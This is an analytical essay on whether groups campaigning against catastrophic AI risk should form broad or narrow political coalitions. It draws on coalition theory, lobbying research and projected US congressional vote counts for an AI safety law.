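# Broad and narrow coalitions for reducing catastrophic risk from AI

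## What a coalition is and what is disputed about its breadth

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Several advocacy groups exist to persuade governments to reduce it, usually by placing legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These groups are small, and far more people have other complaints about AI: that chatbots harm children, that employers will use it to replace staff, that it copies artists' work, or that data centres push up electricity bills. A group worried about catastrophe can recruit these people as allies and take on some of their causes in return, or it can keep to a few demands about catastrophic risk and ask them to support only those.

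For years, the question of breadth hardly came up. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, describes a field that worked mostly through jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. The results included Britain's AI Security Institute and an American executive order of October 2023. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and some campaigners turned to protests and hunger strikes. How public a campaign is doesn't determine how broad its coalition is, since protesters can share a single demand and a lobbyist can work quietly for a dozen partners.

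### Coalitions, and four things "broad" can mean

A coalition consists of organisations or politicians who coordinate towards a shared political aim while remaining separate. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, use much the same definition for protest movements, but add that member organisations pool resources. They also note how much coalitions differ in duration and formality.

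A coalition of legislators can win outright if it has enough votes, which anyone can count. Advocacy groups have no votes in the legislature, so their coalition can't reach a majority by adding members. They bring money, expertise, volunteers and the prospect of opposition at the next election.

How long members work together also matters. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a body of more than two dozen members who plan to write and advance bills together. By contrast, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the 99 senators needed to agree only on that vote.

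Lasting alliances take more work. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, studied successful and failed attempts to build coalitions around the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. They describe coalitions as needing continual management of conflicts among members, and they found that common interests and a common framing were necessary for a coalition to form but not sufficient. How much work a coalition takes probably depends on how closely its members are tied. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), reviewing research on how coalitions form, suggests that members who deal with each other often may depend more on shared beliefs than members of a loose affiliation do.

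People who argue about "broad" coalitions use the word in at least four senses, and AI politics has an example of each.

- **Many members.** More than 500 organisations have joined a call for a national moratorium on data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by a supporter. The list is long, but the demand is single and definite.
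- **Varied members.** The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition is tiny. Its members, as *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* lists them, include a university chapter of effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work), a Democratic student group and two unions of about 1,000 members each. They have little in common apart from the aim, which centres on an international treaty.
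- **Many issues.** Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required a public safety plan from the largest developers and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could reach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how it died in the state Senate after the White House objected. One legislator can write a bill on many issues with no coalition behind it at all.
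- **A loosely worded demand.** Almost anyone can sign a call for "responsible AI", including people who would vote against each other on every clause of an actual law.

Breadth should refer to the variety of a coalition's members and the number of issues it campaigns on, not to its size or the vagueness of its demands. These distinctions matter because a coalition can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions, its organising director Felix de Simone told Transformer. Its members therefore support the same demand for different reasons. Objections to campaigning on many issues at once have little force against such a group, and evidence that varied allies help a campaign doesn't show that a vague demand would help too.

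### Comparing a narrow bill with a broad one

Arguments about breadth tend to run together the chance of passing a law and the worth of the law that passes. It helps to write both down:

expected gain = (probability that the measure becomes law) × (share of the wanted risk reduction it keeps) − (cost of maintaining the alliance)

The share runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is everything the group would include in a bill it wrote alone. The cost has to be in the same unit, which is awkward, but it can be thought of as the risk reduction the group could have achieved elsewhere with the same money, staff time and favours.

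Suppose, using invented numbers, that a narrow bill has a 10% chance of becoming law and keeps all of its content, while a broad bill has a 25% chance and keeps 40%. Multiplying the chance of passage by the share of content kept gives both bills a score of 0.10 (0.10 × 1 and 0.25 × 0.40). If maintaining the broad alliance lowers its score by 0.02 more than running the narrow campaign does, the broad bill needs either a 30% chance of passing or 48% of the content to tie again.

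More generally, if the narrow bill keeps everything and the costs are equal, the broad bill is better only when the share of the content it keeps is larger than the narrow bill's chance of passing divided by the broad bill's. In the example, that threshold is 10/25, or 40%. So the worse a group's prospects alone, the more dilution it can accept. If the narrow bill had a 2% chance, a broad bill with a 25% chance would need to keep just more than 8%. If the narrow bill had a 50% chance, allies could at most double it, so a broad bill that dropped more than half the content would be worse however many votes they brought.

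The share falls when the group gives up clauses to win partners, or when the partners later bargain those clauses away. How often either happens is an empirical question. Adding issues does not by itself lower the share, since a chapter on child safety can be added without weakening an audit requirement.

The formula also covers only one bill at one moment, and it leaves out at least three things that could reverse its result. The first is the effect on later legislation. A weak law may give regulators a basis for a stronger one, or it may lead legislators to think they have dealt with the subject. The second is reputation, since a group that teams up with a discredited ally may be hurt by the association on every later bill. The third is harm from bad laws. With a share between 0 and 1, the worst law scores the same as no law. But a law can leave people less protected than before, for instance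 by cancelling stronger existing rules, and then the share should be negative.

### The actors

Groups that campaign on catastrophic risk differ more in method than in aim. ControlAI briefs legislators directly on the risk of extinction, PauseAI organises protests, and the Public First network spends on elections in both parties. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the AI company Anthropic's gift to that network's non-profit arm at $40 million.

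The other campaigners are much more varied, and some distrust the catastrophic-risk groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace the public quarrel to March 2023, when an open letter called for AI companies to pause training their largest systems for at least six months, and researchers who study AI's present harms replied that the letter focused too much on speculative ones. Gage distinguishes the "AI Ethics" faction, made up of those researchers and their allies, from left-wing populists who object to who controls the technology and from Trump-supporting voters who have turned against data centres.

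AI companies are no more united. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman fund Leading the Future, a political spending network that wants a single federal law to replace state rules. Anthropic funds campaigns on the other side. Companies can also recruit allies that safety groups might want. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that AI companies and labour unions formed a joint group on data centres in September 2026.

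Party is an imperfect guide to legislators' views on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the main federal bill on frontier developers came from a Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Representative Lori Trahan. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah among conservatives who worry about AI's effects on children, families and local communities.

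### Preemption

Under preemption, federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It comes up in most American fights over AI because states have passed AI laws while Congress has enacted no comprehensive one. Companies want a single standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

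Floor preemption is milder than ordinary preemption because it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Suppose Congress required developers to undergo an audit every year and one state required an audit every six months. Ordinary preemption would override the state's rule, while floor preemption would leave it in place but override a state rule that required an audit only every three years. Real laws are seldom so easy to rank. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists, among other open questions, who would judge whether a state law is "more protective".

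Preemption is difficult for a coalition because its partners stand to lose different things. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), combined twice-yearly audits of four frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. A group that cares only about catastrophe might consider that trade, but a group that had spent years on state consumer protections would have much more reason to refuse. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, saying the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In addition, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

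The two representatives' next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, divided federal and state authority differently. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would keep state rules that protect minors. Child-safety campaigners would lose little under that text. Catastrophic-risk groups could no longer seek the rules they most want from the states and would depend on the federal version being good. In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into floor preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, argued at a panel for leaving children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith (2026) reports in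 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The case for breadth and the case for focus

Most of the disagreement is about the first two quantities in the formula. Advocates of breadth think a narrow bill's chances are poor and likely to stay poor. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, and the industry has far more money than its critics. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues in the same article that the cause will stay weaker than the industry until it joins constituencies with power of their own. Supporters of breadth also point to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of very large models to have safety protocols, yearly audits and whistleblower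 protections. Frontier developers fought even these modest requirements, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The example is less clear than it looks, because the bill had won a majority in the legislature. Still, more allies might have made it harder to veto. And if a group acting alone has only a few per cent chance of success, it can concede a great deal to allies and still gain.

Advocates of focus doubt that the popular measures would do much to reduce catastrophic risk. In November 2026, for example, voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts. But the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out that blocked projects can move to other states or countries, and that developers can make models more capable through more efficient algorithms without new buildings.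 A campaign could therefore win every such vote without changing catastrophic risk much. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, also worries that partners with more popular causes would take over the movement.

Some who favour focus also think the narrow bill is more likely to pass than it looks. Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's lobbying plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so the first job is to tell them plainly. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* rejects extinction as a message for the general public, but it credits a three-person ControlAI team with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The team won this varied support for one issue without taking on anyone else's cause. However, publicly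 backing safety measures is much easier for a parliamentarian than voting for a binding rule that the industry opposes, and the probability in the formula refers to that vote.

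## How large a winning coalition should be

A coalition that stops recruiting once it has enough votes makes as few concessions as possible, but it fails if anyone leaves. Recruiting more members makes it safer against defections but gives it more people to satisfy. The number of votes needed depends on the legislature and, in Washington, also on the president.

### The votes a federal AI law needs from January 2027

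Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 seats in the new House. That is one more than in the November count, because a Democrat won a Minnesota recount by 317 votes in early December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that Republicans are favoured to win the runoffs for two Louisiana seats on 12 December. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats include independents who sit with the party.

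A bill passes the House by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill, prolonging debate so that it never comes to a vote, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Some budget measures are exempt from this rule, but duties for AI developers would rarely qualify. If the president vetoes the bill, two thirds of those voting in each chamber can override the veto.

| | House votes | Republicans among them | Senate votes | Republicans among them |
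|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president signs | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| The president vetoes | 290 | 30 | 67 | 11 |

These figures assume that every seat is filled, every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. House Democrats could lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill the president will sign, but Senate Democrats would need another Republican vote for each member they lost.

If the president opposes a bill, its supporters therefore have to win over another seven senators and 30 representatives. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" under a Democratic Congress, and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". An override would need votes from a quarter of the Senate's 44 Republicans and about 17% of those in the House, so it would be harder in the Senate.

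### Riker's case for stopping at enough

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that politicians recruit as many partners as they think they need to win and no more. He expected them to form minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. A coalition that could lose a member and still win is called oversized.

*Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani 2026) sets out the four premises of this "size principle". The contest is zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. The players are rational, which for Riker meant roughly that they want to win. They have full information about the game and each other's moves. They can also make side payments, so a leader can offer a recruit part of the winnings.

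Suppose 101 legislators each stake one dollar and any majority may take the minority's stakes. A coalition of 51 collects $50, or about 98 cents a member. A coalition of 61 collects only $40, or about 66 cents a member, so 51 of its members would gain by expelling the other ten and taking their dollars too. A coalition of all 101 collects nothing, because there is no minority to take from.

Because this example assumes a zero-sum game, a surplus member takes a share of the winnings and also shrinks them by the dollar he would have lost. The other members have full information and are rational, so they see that they can win without him and exclude him. Side payments let a leader recruit whoever is cheapest, regardless of that person's views on policy.

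Riker also considered coalitions whose value rises with size up to some peak and then falls. For these, he ruled out only the sizes beyond the peak. So even in his own theory, the argument against extra members is weaker when those members make the victory worth more.

Riker's evidence came from very large coalitions that shrank. After the War of 1812, for instance, the Federalist Party all but vanished and nearly every American politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. That party broke into factions, and when Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he pushed some of its members out and confronted those who opposed him. Riker thought this happened because a party containing two opposed interests can satisfy neither.

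This is weak support, since Riker picked the episodes himself. The principle is also hard to refute once it refers to what leaders believe, because anyone can explain an oversized coalition by saying its leaders miscounted. *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (Shepsle, 1974) defended the principle against a critic, but did so using one particular theory of what counts as a solution to such a game.

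### Gamson on shares and Axelrod on neighbours

Riker's theory leaves open how the winners divide what they win. The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1961 that participants expect each other to demand a share in proportion to what they contribute. If they do demand this, each has a reason to keep the coalition small. A party with 30 seats would get 59% of the payoff in a coalition of 51 seats and 43% in a coalition of 70.

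Researchers studying European cabinets later turned Gamson's suggestion into a "law", under which a party that supplies 30% of a government's seats gets about 30% of its ministries. In *Gamson going global*, Chaisty and Power (2024) tested the law on coalition governments in 97 countries between 1966 and 2019. It fitted European parliamentary systems best and presidential systems worst. They attribute the difference to presidents having more freedom, because they stay in office even if their coalition partners are unhappy.

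The law is thus a doubtful guide to American legislation, where coalition partners aren't dividing ministries anyway. If four Republican senators joined 56 Democrats, proportional shares would give the Republicans about 7% of whatever the coalition had to divide. But they could hold out for far more, because the Democrats couldn't overcome a filibuster without them.

Neither rule depends on what the partners want from policy. Robert Axelrod, in *Conflict of Interest* (1970), added the requirement that partners be adjacent on the policy spectrum, since neighbours disagree less. Suppose four parties, ordered from left to right, have 30, 10, 25 and 35 of 100 seats. The first and third together hold 55 seats, a majority, and a theory based only on seat counts would favour that pair. Axelrod would expect them to include the second party, for a total of 65 seats, because it sits between them. His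 theory therefore allows members whose votes the coalition doesn't need.

Axelrod tested his rule on Italy's eight-party system. Ten of the 17 coalitions he examined fitted it, whereas picking winning combinations at random would have produced about 0.3 matches on average. The difference is large, but random choice is a weak baseline because it gives an alliance of the extremes the same chance as any other.

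It isn't obvious who is adjacent to whom on AI. A Republican who distrusts technology companies may be closer to a left-wing Democrat on what duties developers should have than to the free-market members of his own party. A coalition that looks scattered on the usual left–right line could therefore still consist of people with similar views on AI, though perhaps not on any other subject.

### Why winners often recruit more than they need

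Oversized coalitions are common. Druckman and Thies (2002) counted 80 of them in European parliamentary democracies since the Second World War, against 74 minimal winning ones. Whether one forms seems to depend partly on which party leads. In *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, Crombez (1994) developed a model in which surplus majorities form when the largest party is relatively small and far from the centre, and found support for it in eleven countries. In the model, as that party grows and becomes more central, it can govern with a bare majority and eventually as a minority. If the same holds for bills, a sponsor with few votes and unusual views will probably need to offer generous terms.

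Barry Weingast offered another explanation in a 1979 article on the norms of Congress. Imagine nine legislators who each want a local project worth 10 to their own district. Each project costs 6, which all nine districts share equally. If five legislators fund only their own projects, every district pays 3.3, so the five gain 6.7 each and the other four lose 3.3. A legislator who doesn't know which group he will be in can expect an average gain of about 2.2. If all nine get their projects, every district pays 6 and is certain of a net gain of 4. The nine therefore have reason to agree in advance to include everyone, a practice political scientists call universalism.

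Universalism requires benefits that Congress can hand out district by district. An AI bill might contain a few, such as research centres or training grants. But Congress can't distribute an audit requirement this way, so the theory better explains why legislators might add spending to an AI bill than why they would support its safety rules.

**Insurance against defection.** Riker himself expected coalitions to grow when information was poor. He imagined 101 players, of whom two rival blocs had 48 members each and five were independent. Each bloc needed three independents to win. If neither knew how the five would respond, it made sense to approach four or five of them. (Damiani points out that Riker never showed why a better offer to just three would not work as well.)

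In the Senate example, the value of such insurance falls quickly with each added senator. Suppose all 56 Democrats are firm and each Republican who promises support has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others. With four Republicans, the bill gets its 60 votes about 66% of the time. A fifth raises that to 92% and a sixth to 98%. By the formula for comparing a narrow bill with a broad one, it would be worth giving up as much as 29% of the bill's content to add the fifth Republican, but no more than 7% of what remained to add the sixth.

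A fifth senator also weakens the bargaining position of the first four, since none of them can now defeat the bill alone. But it is optimistic to assume that senators would defect independently. If one angry statement from the president would scare off all the Republicans together, a fifth senator of the same kind adds almost no protection. A senator who supports the bill for a different reason, such as worry about China rather than about children, probably protects it better.

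A larger coalition might also help a law survive the next election. President Biden's executive order on AI needed no votes in Congress, and his successor could rescind it alone. A statute is harder to undo, because 41 senators can filibuster a repeal. A coalition that passed a law with 60 votes could lose 19 and still prevent its repeal by ordinary legislation. Surplus votes at passage therefore add less to a law's survival than one might expect. They may matter more in later fights over funding and enforcement, where a hostile government can badly weaken a law without repealing it.

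### When a larger coalition is cheaper

All these explanations treat extra members as a disadvantage that other benefits may outweigh. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that extra members can make a coalition cheaper. In their model, two rivals bid for legislators' votes in turn, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition.

Suppose nine legislators have no opinion on a bill. A supporter makes her offers first. An opponent with a budget of W then makes his, and he gets the vote of any legislator she hasn't paid. If she pays only five, he already has the other four and needs to flip just one. He can spend his whole budget on that one, so she must offer each of the five at least W, which costs her 5W. If she pays all nine, he has to flip five. Paying each legislator W/5 is then enough to make any five cost him his whole budget,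 and her total is only 9W/5.

| Legislators she pays | Number he must flip | Payment to each | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

Real legislators have opinions about the bill, which limit how large a coalition she should build. Suppose the ninth legislator dislikes the bill so much that she would have to pay him W just to make him indifferent. Including him would bring her total to 2.8W, so she would do better to stop at eight and pay 2W. He is worth recruiting only if overcoming his dislike costs less than 0.2W.

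Groseclose and Snyder concluded that minimal winning coalitions should be rare. The theorist Banks later found a counterexample to one of their propositions. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder conceded the error and repaired the proposition by also assuming that the winning buyer doesn't pay every member of her coalition. The sums for nine legislators don't depend on that proposition.

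The same reasoning applies to the Senate from 2027. If the 56 Democrats are immune to offers and the Republicans have no opinion, winning over exactly four Republicans costs 4W, because the opponent needs to flip only one of them. Winning over five costs 2.5W, and winning over eight costs 1.6W. A campaign that expects a well-funded attack just before the vote should therefore try to win over more than four Republicans.

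AI legislation does attract late attacks, such as the White House's objection to Utah's HB 286. But the veto of California's SB 1047 shows the risk of applying the model too directly. A few more votes in the legislature would not have bound the governor unless they were enough to override his veto. When a president or governor acts last, a surplus short of two thirds may make a veto more embarrassing but can't prevent it.

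### Whether an extra supporter shrinks the prize

Riker's legislators were dividing money, but protection from catastrophe is a public good. One person's safety takes nothing from anyone else's, so adding supporters to a coalition doesn't leave less safety for the existing members. Nobody can easily exclude people who didn't pay for it, either. If a federal audit makes an AI model less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, it protects the senator who voted against the audit as much as the senator who proposed it.

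So the zero-sum premise does not hold for the main thing that safety campaigners want, and Riker's chief reason for expelling surplus members does not apply. Surplus members might even help, for instance if wide support persuades companies to comply without years of lawsuits.

Other parts of the prize remain scarce. Only a few politicians can be known as a law's authors, and only one committee can take the lead in overseeing it. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a select House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Any control over AI policy that the panel gained would have come at the committees' expense.

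Each new supporter may also ask for a change to the text. Such changes are the nearest thing to side payments in AI legislation, but unlike the payments in the models, one clause can satisfy many legislators at once. A clause on chip exports that wins over one senator worried about China may win over six more without further changes, but a senator who cares mainly about electricity prices would need a different clause. A coalition therefore has to change the text more to add new kinds of partners than to add more of the same kind. Some of the changes new partners want won't harm the original aim, and a campaigner has no reason to refuse those merely because the coalition already has enough votes.

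The assumption of full information also fails. Nobody knows which bill the president would sign, so it is unclear whether a bill needs 60 senators to end a filibuster or 67 to override a veto. A coalition of 63 would be larger than necessary if he signed the bill but too small if he vetoed it.

Riker's theory doesn't cover the free-rider problem, which arises because safety is a public good. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the result while leaving the work to others.

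Suppose ten organisations each value an AI safety law at 100, and that a serious effort by any one of them takes resources it values at 3 and raises the chance of passage by two percentage points. The effort is worth 2 to the organisation that makes it and 20 to the ten together. All ten would gain if they all made the effort, but each does better by doing nothing. Recruiting ten more such organisations raises the total value of each effort to 40 but still leaves it worth only 2 to the organisation that makes it. A coalition with a long list of endorsements can therefore look active even when its members are doing little.

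Olson saw two main solutions. A member with a large enough stake may do the work alone. In this example, an organisation that valued the law at 1,000 would spend 3 on its own effort and gain 20 from it. Alternatively, organisers can offer selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive. For an advocacy group, these might be a grant, a place in the drafting negotiations or public credit that helps it recruit.

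Adding a partner's own issue to the bill solves only part of this problem. A child-safety clause gives child-safety groups a reason, perhaps a strong one, to want the bill to pass. But if there are twenty such groups, each can still leave the lobbying to the other nineteen.

### Which partners would bring the missing votes

Only Republicans can supply the four or eleven senators that Democrats lack. A new partner therefore helps the vote count if it can win over Republicans or keep a Democrat from defecting, but not if it appeals only to Democrats who already support the bill. Theory suggests approaching Republicans who are slightly opposed to the bill. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) found that lobbyists who can tailor their offers should pay the most to such legislators, since firm supporters don't need persuading and firm opponents cost too much.

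Few Republicans have publicly backed rules on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so fewer than 11 are Republicans, well short of the 30 needed to override a veto in the House. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-chairs the new House AI caucus, which may bring in others. But a bill needs Republican support in the Senate first.

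National-security hawks look like the most promising partners. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. That bill has an advantage over a separate AI law because Congress treats it as one that has to pass and a president can't veto it lightly. But a senator who wants to deny chips to China may also want American companies to build more powerful models as fast as they can. He could vote for export limits and against any restraint on American developers.

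Campaigners on electricity bills can point to more votes. In November 2026 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, introduced by the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito and others, that includes protections for households against the energy costs of data centres. Democrats held 47 seats, so at least 26 Republicans voted yes, more than twice the number needed for an override in the next Senate. However, the bill also changes the federal permitting process, which may be what many of them wanted, and the vote only moved it to the amendment stage. The vote shows that Republicans will support a bill that mentions data centres, but it is little evidence of whether the same senators would accept outside audits of AI models.

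Partners concerned with legal liability or jobs have so far brought individual sponsors. Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill to let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota worked with the Democrat Mark Warner on a commission to study how workers can adapt to AI. Hawley's bill is close to the concerns of safety groups, because an agent that breaks into computer systems without permission is a small example of the loss of control they fear. The sponsor of a bill like that might need only a modest concession to support a wider safety law. Supporting a study commission takes little commitment and is weak evidence that a senator would support such a law.

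Allies on the left add less to this count. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Crowell & Moring name no Republican sponsor. Left-wing groups could still help keep all 56 Democratic senators together, since losing one would raise the number of Republicans needed from four to five. But if a clause that pleases those groups loses one of the four Republicans, the bill would not have the votes to overcome a filibuster.

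Trahan faces a version of this choice over her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. She could get it through the House without Obernolte or any other Republican. In the Senate, her party would still need four Republicans, or eleven without the president's agreement.

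## What diverse alliances add to political influence

A coalition partner may be useful even if it can't win over any of the Republican senators whose votes a bill still needs. If a nurses' union and a chip maker both back an AI bill, legislators with no ties to either may view the bill more favorably. Researchers who study lobbying usually call a coalition diverse when its members represent different industries or causes.

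### How unlike partners could help

Diverse partners can supply resources that the others lack. An AI safety group may have researchers who can draft an audit clause but no members in West Virginia, while a union may have thousands of members there but nobody who can read a technical evaluation. Phinney, in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), argues that advocates for the poor make up for scarce resources by working with diverse partners, whom they chose issue by issue in the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. *The Power of Coalitions* describes a similar pattern in California health policy between 1980 and 2010, where a coalition that drew in labour and some health-care providers became an accepted participant in a field that business had dominated. These are histories of single policy areas, so they can show how pooling resources works but not how often it succeeds. If alliances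 gain influence only by pooling resources, a partner helps only as much as it contributes, and it would help even if legislators never learned of the alliance.

Partners also know different things. A child-safety group can describe how families use chatbots, and a developer can estimate what an audit would cost. This knowledge should matter most to officials who need technical detail, and it should improve the proposal as well as its chances of being adopted.

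However, allies may not tell policymakers everything they know. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk 2024) models two groups that can each test a policy and show the result to a policymaker. In one illustration, the policymaker initially gives the policy a 25% chance of being good. One favourable test raises this to 60% and two raise it to 87%, but one favourable and one unfavourable test together raise it only to 33%.

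Suppose a legislator's alternative to the allies' policy has a 45% chance of being good. If the allies have one favourable and one unfavourable test result, they can show her only the favourable one. Because tests are costly, she can't tell whether they hid a bad result or never ran a second test. Even allowing for a possible hidden result, she puts the policy's chance of being good at 51% and adopts it, although she would have kept her alternative had she seen both results. If the alternative had a 70% chance of being good, the allies would need two favourable results to persuade her and would gain by combining what they know. An alliance can therefore leave legislators better or worse informed, depending on how hard they are to convince.

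Partners with different interests may also reassure legislators who haven't studied a bill. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress (2013)* proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of the content of its claims. Suppose a senator thinks a bill has a 40% chance of being harmless to employers in her state. A safety group would endorse it either way, so she learns nothing about employers from its support. A business association would endorse 60% of harmless bills but only 10% of harmful ones. If the association endorses this bill, she should raise her estimate to 80%.

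The value of this signal depends on why the association signed. If the sponsors won it over with an unrelated tax credit, it might also endorse half of all harmful bills. In that case, the senator should raise her estimate only to about 44%. Campaigners who recruit a partner by adding its cause to a bill may therefore gain its resources but lose much of the signal. If signals matter, the best partner is one that legislators expected to object, and its support helps most when they are unsure how others will receive the bill.

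### Evidence from legislatures

The largest study of Congress supports the view that the variety of a bill's supporters matters more than their number. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), a dissertation later developed into an article, examined 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, Lorenz counted the industries and causes among the organisations that publicly supported it and subtracted the count for its opponents. He then checked whether a committee held a session to amend the bill or sent it on to the full chamber, neither of which happens to most bills.

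Bills backed by a wider range of industries and causes were more likely to receive committee action. An increase in that range from one standard deviation below the average to one above, or about 18 more industries and causes, was associated with a 9.3% increase in the probability of action (apparently in percentage points). An increase of two standard deviations, over the same interval, in the number of supporters minus opponents was associated with a 10.8% decrease. Campaign contributions made no clear difference.

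A rough calculation from Lorenz's estimates suggests that, when a coalition already outnumbers its opponents, adding a supporter from an industry or cause already represented lowers the odds of committee action by about 1%, while adding one from a new industry or cause raises them by about 2%. The bill's sponsor matters far more. The odds were about 12 times as high when the sponsor belonged to the majority party and sat on the committee as when the sponsor was a minority-party member outside it.

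In his summary for LegBranch, *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz adds that diversity helped more when no single party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. That will be the case from January 2027. His example is the 2017 tax cuts, although they passed under unified government. More organisations opposed the cuts than supported them, but the opponents represented a narrower range of interests.

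Lorenz's data end in 2014, and the signal a diverse coalition sends may have weakened since. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025) discusses Jesse Crosson's finding that groups increasingly take positions outside their own fields to unite their party's coalition. If an environmental group and a union endorse the same AI bill today, a Republican may learn only that Democrats like it. The two groups would count as diverse by Lorenz's measure but might win few extra votes in the Senate.

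Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, found a similar pattern among 1,914 climate-related bills in the California Assembly between 2001 and 2020. They used the letters that organisations send to legislative committees and calculated an "effective number" of types of supporter:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is one type's share of the supporting letters. If six of ten letters come from conventional energy organisations and one comes from each of four other types, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5, even though five types are represented.

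They combined this number with a count of supporters that were not major lobbyists. As the combined index rose from 0 to 7, the predicted chance of getting through committee rose from 52% to 84%. But a bill with no letters scores 0, so some of the difference is between having support and having none. A bill with 51 such supporters of an effective 1.6 types scored almost the same as one with 23 letters from an effective 3.2 types.

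When Cohen and colleagues measured variety separately from the number of letters, a bill's predicted chance of passage rose with variety from 40% to over 99%. Letters can hardly have that much effect on their own, so the result suggests that popular or uncontroversial bills attract varied letters. The combined index made no difference once ten or more major lobbying organisations wrote in support. Letters from small and varied groups may therefore do little for a bill that already has powerful supporters.

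### Evidence from agencies

A law on frontier developers would leave many details to an agency, which would publish draft rules and invite comments. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied lobbying coalitions at this stage of rulemaking and, in Dodyk's summary, found that coalitions had influence when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with varied types of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. This makes some sense, because officials writing a rule don't need votes from both parties and may care more about whether it will work. A group may therefore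 need different partners to influence how an agency applies a law than it needed to pass it.

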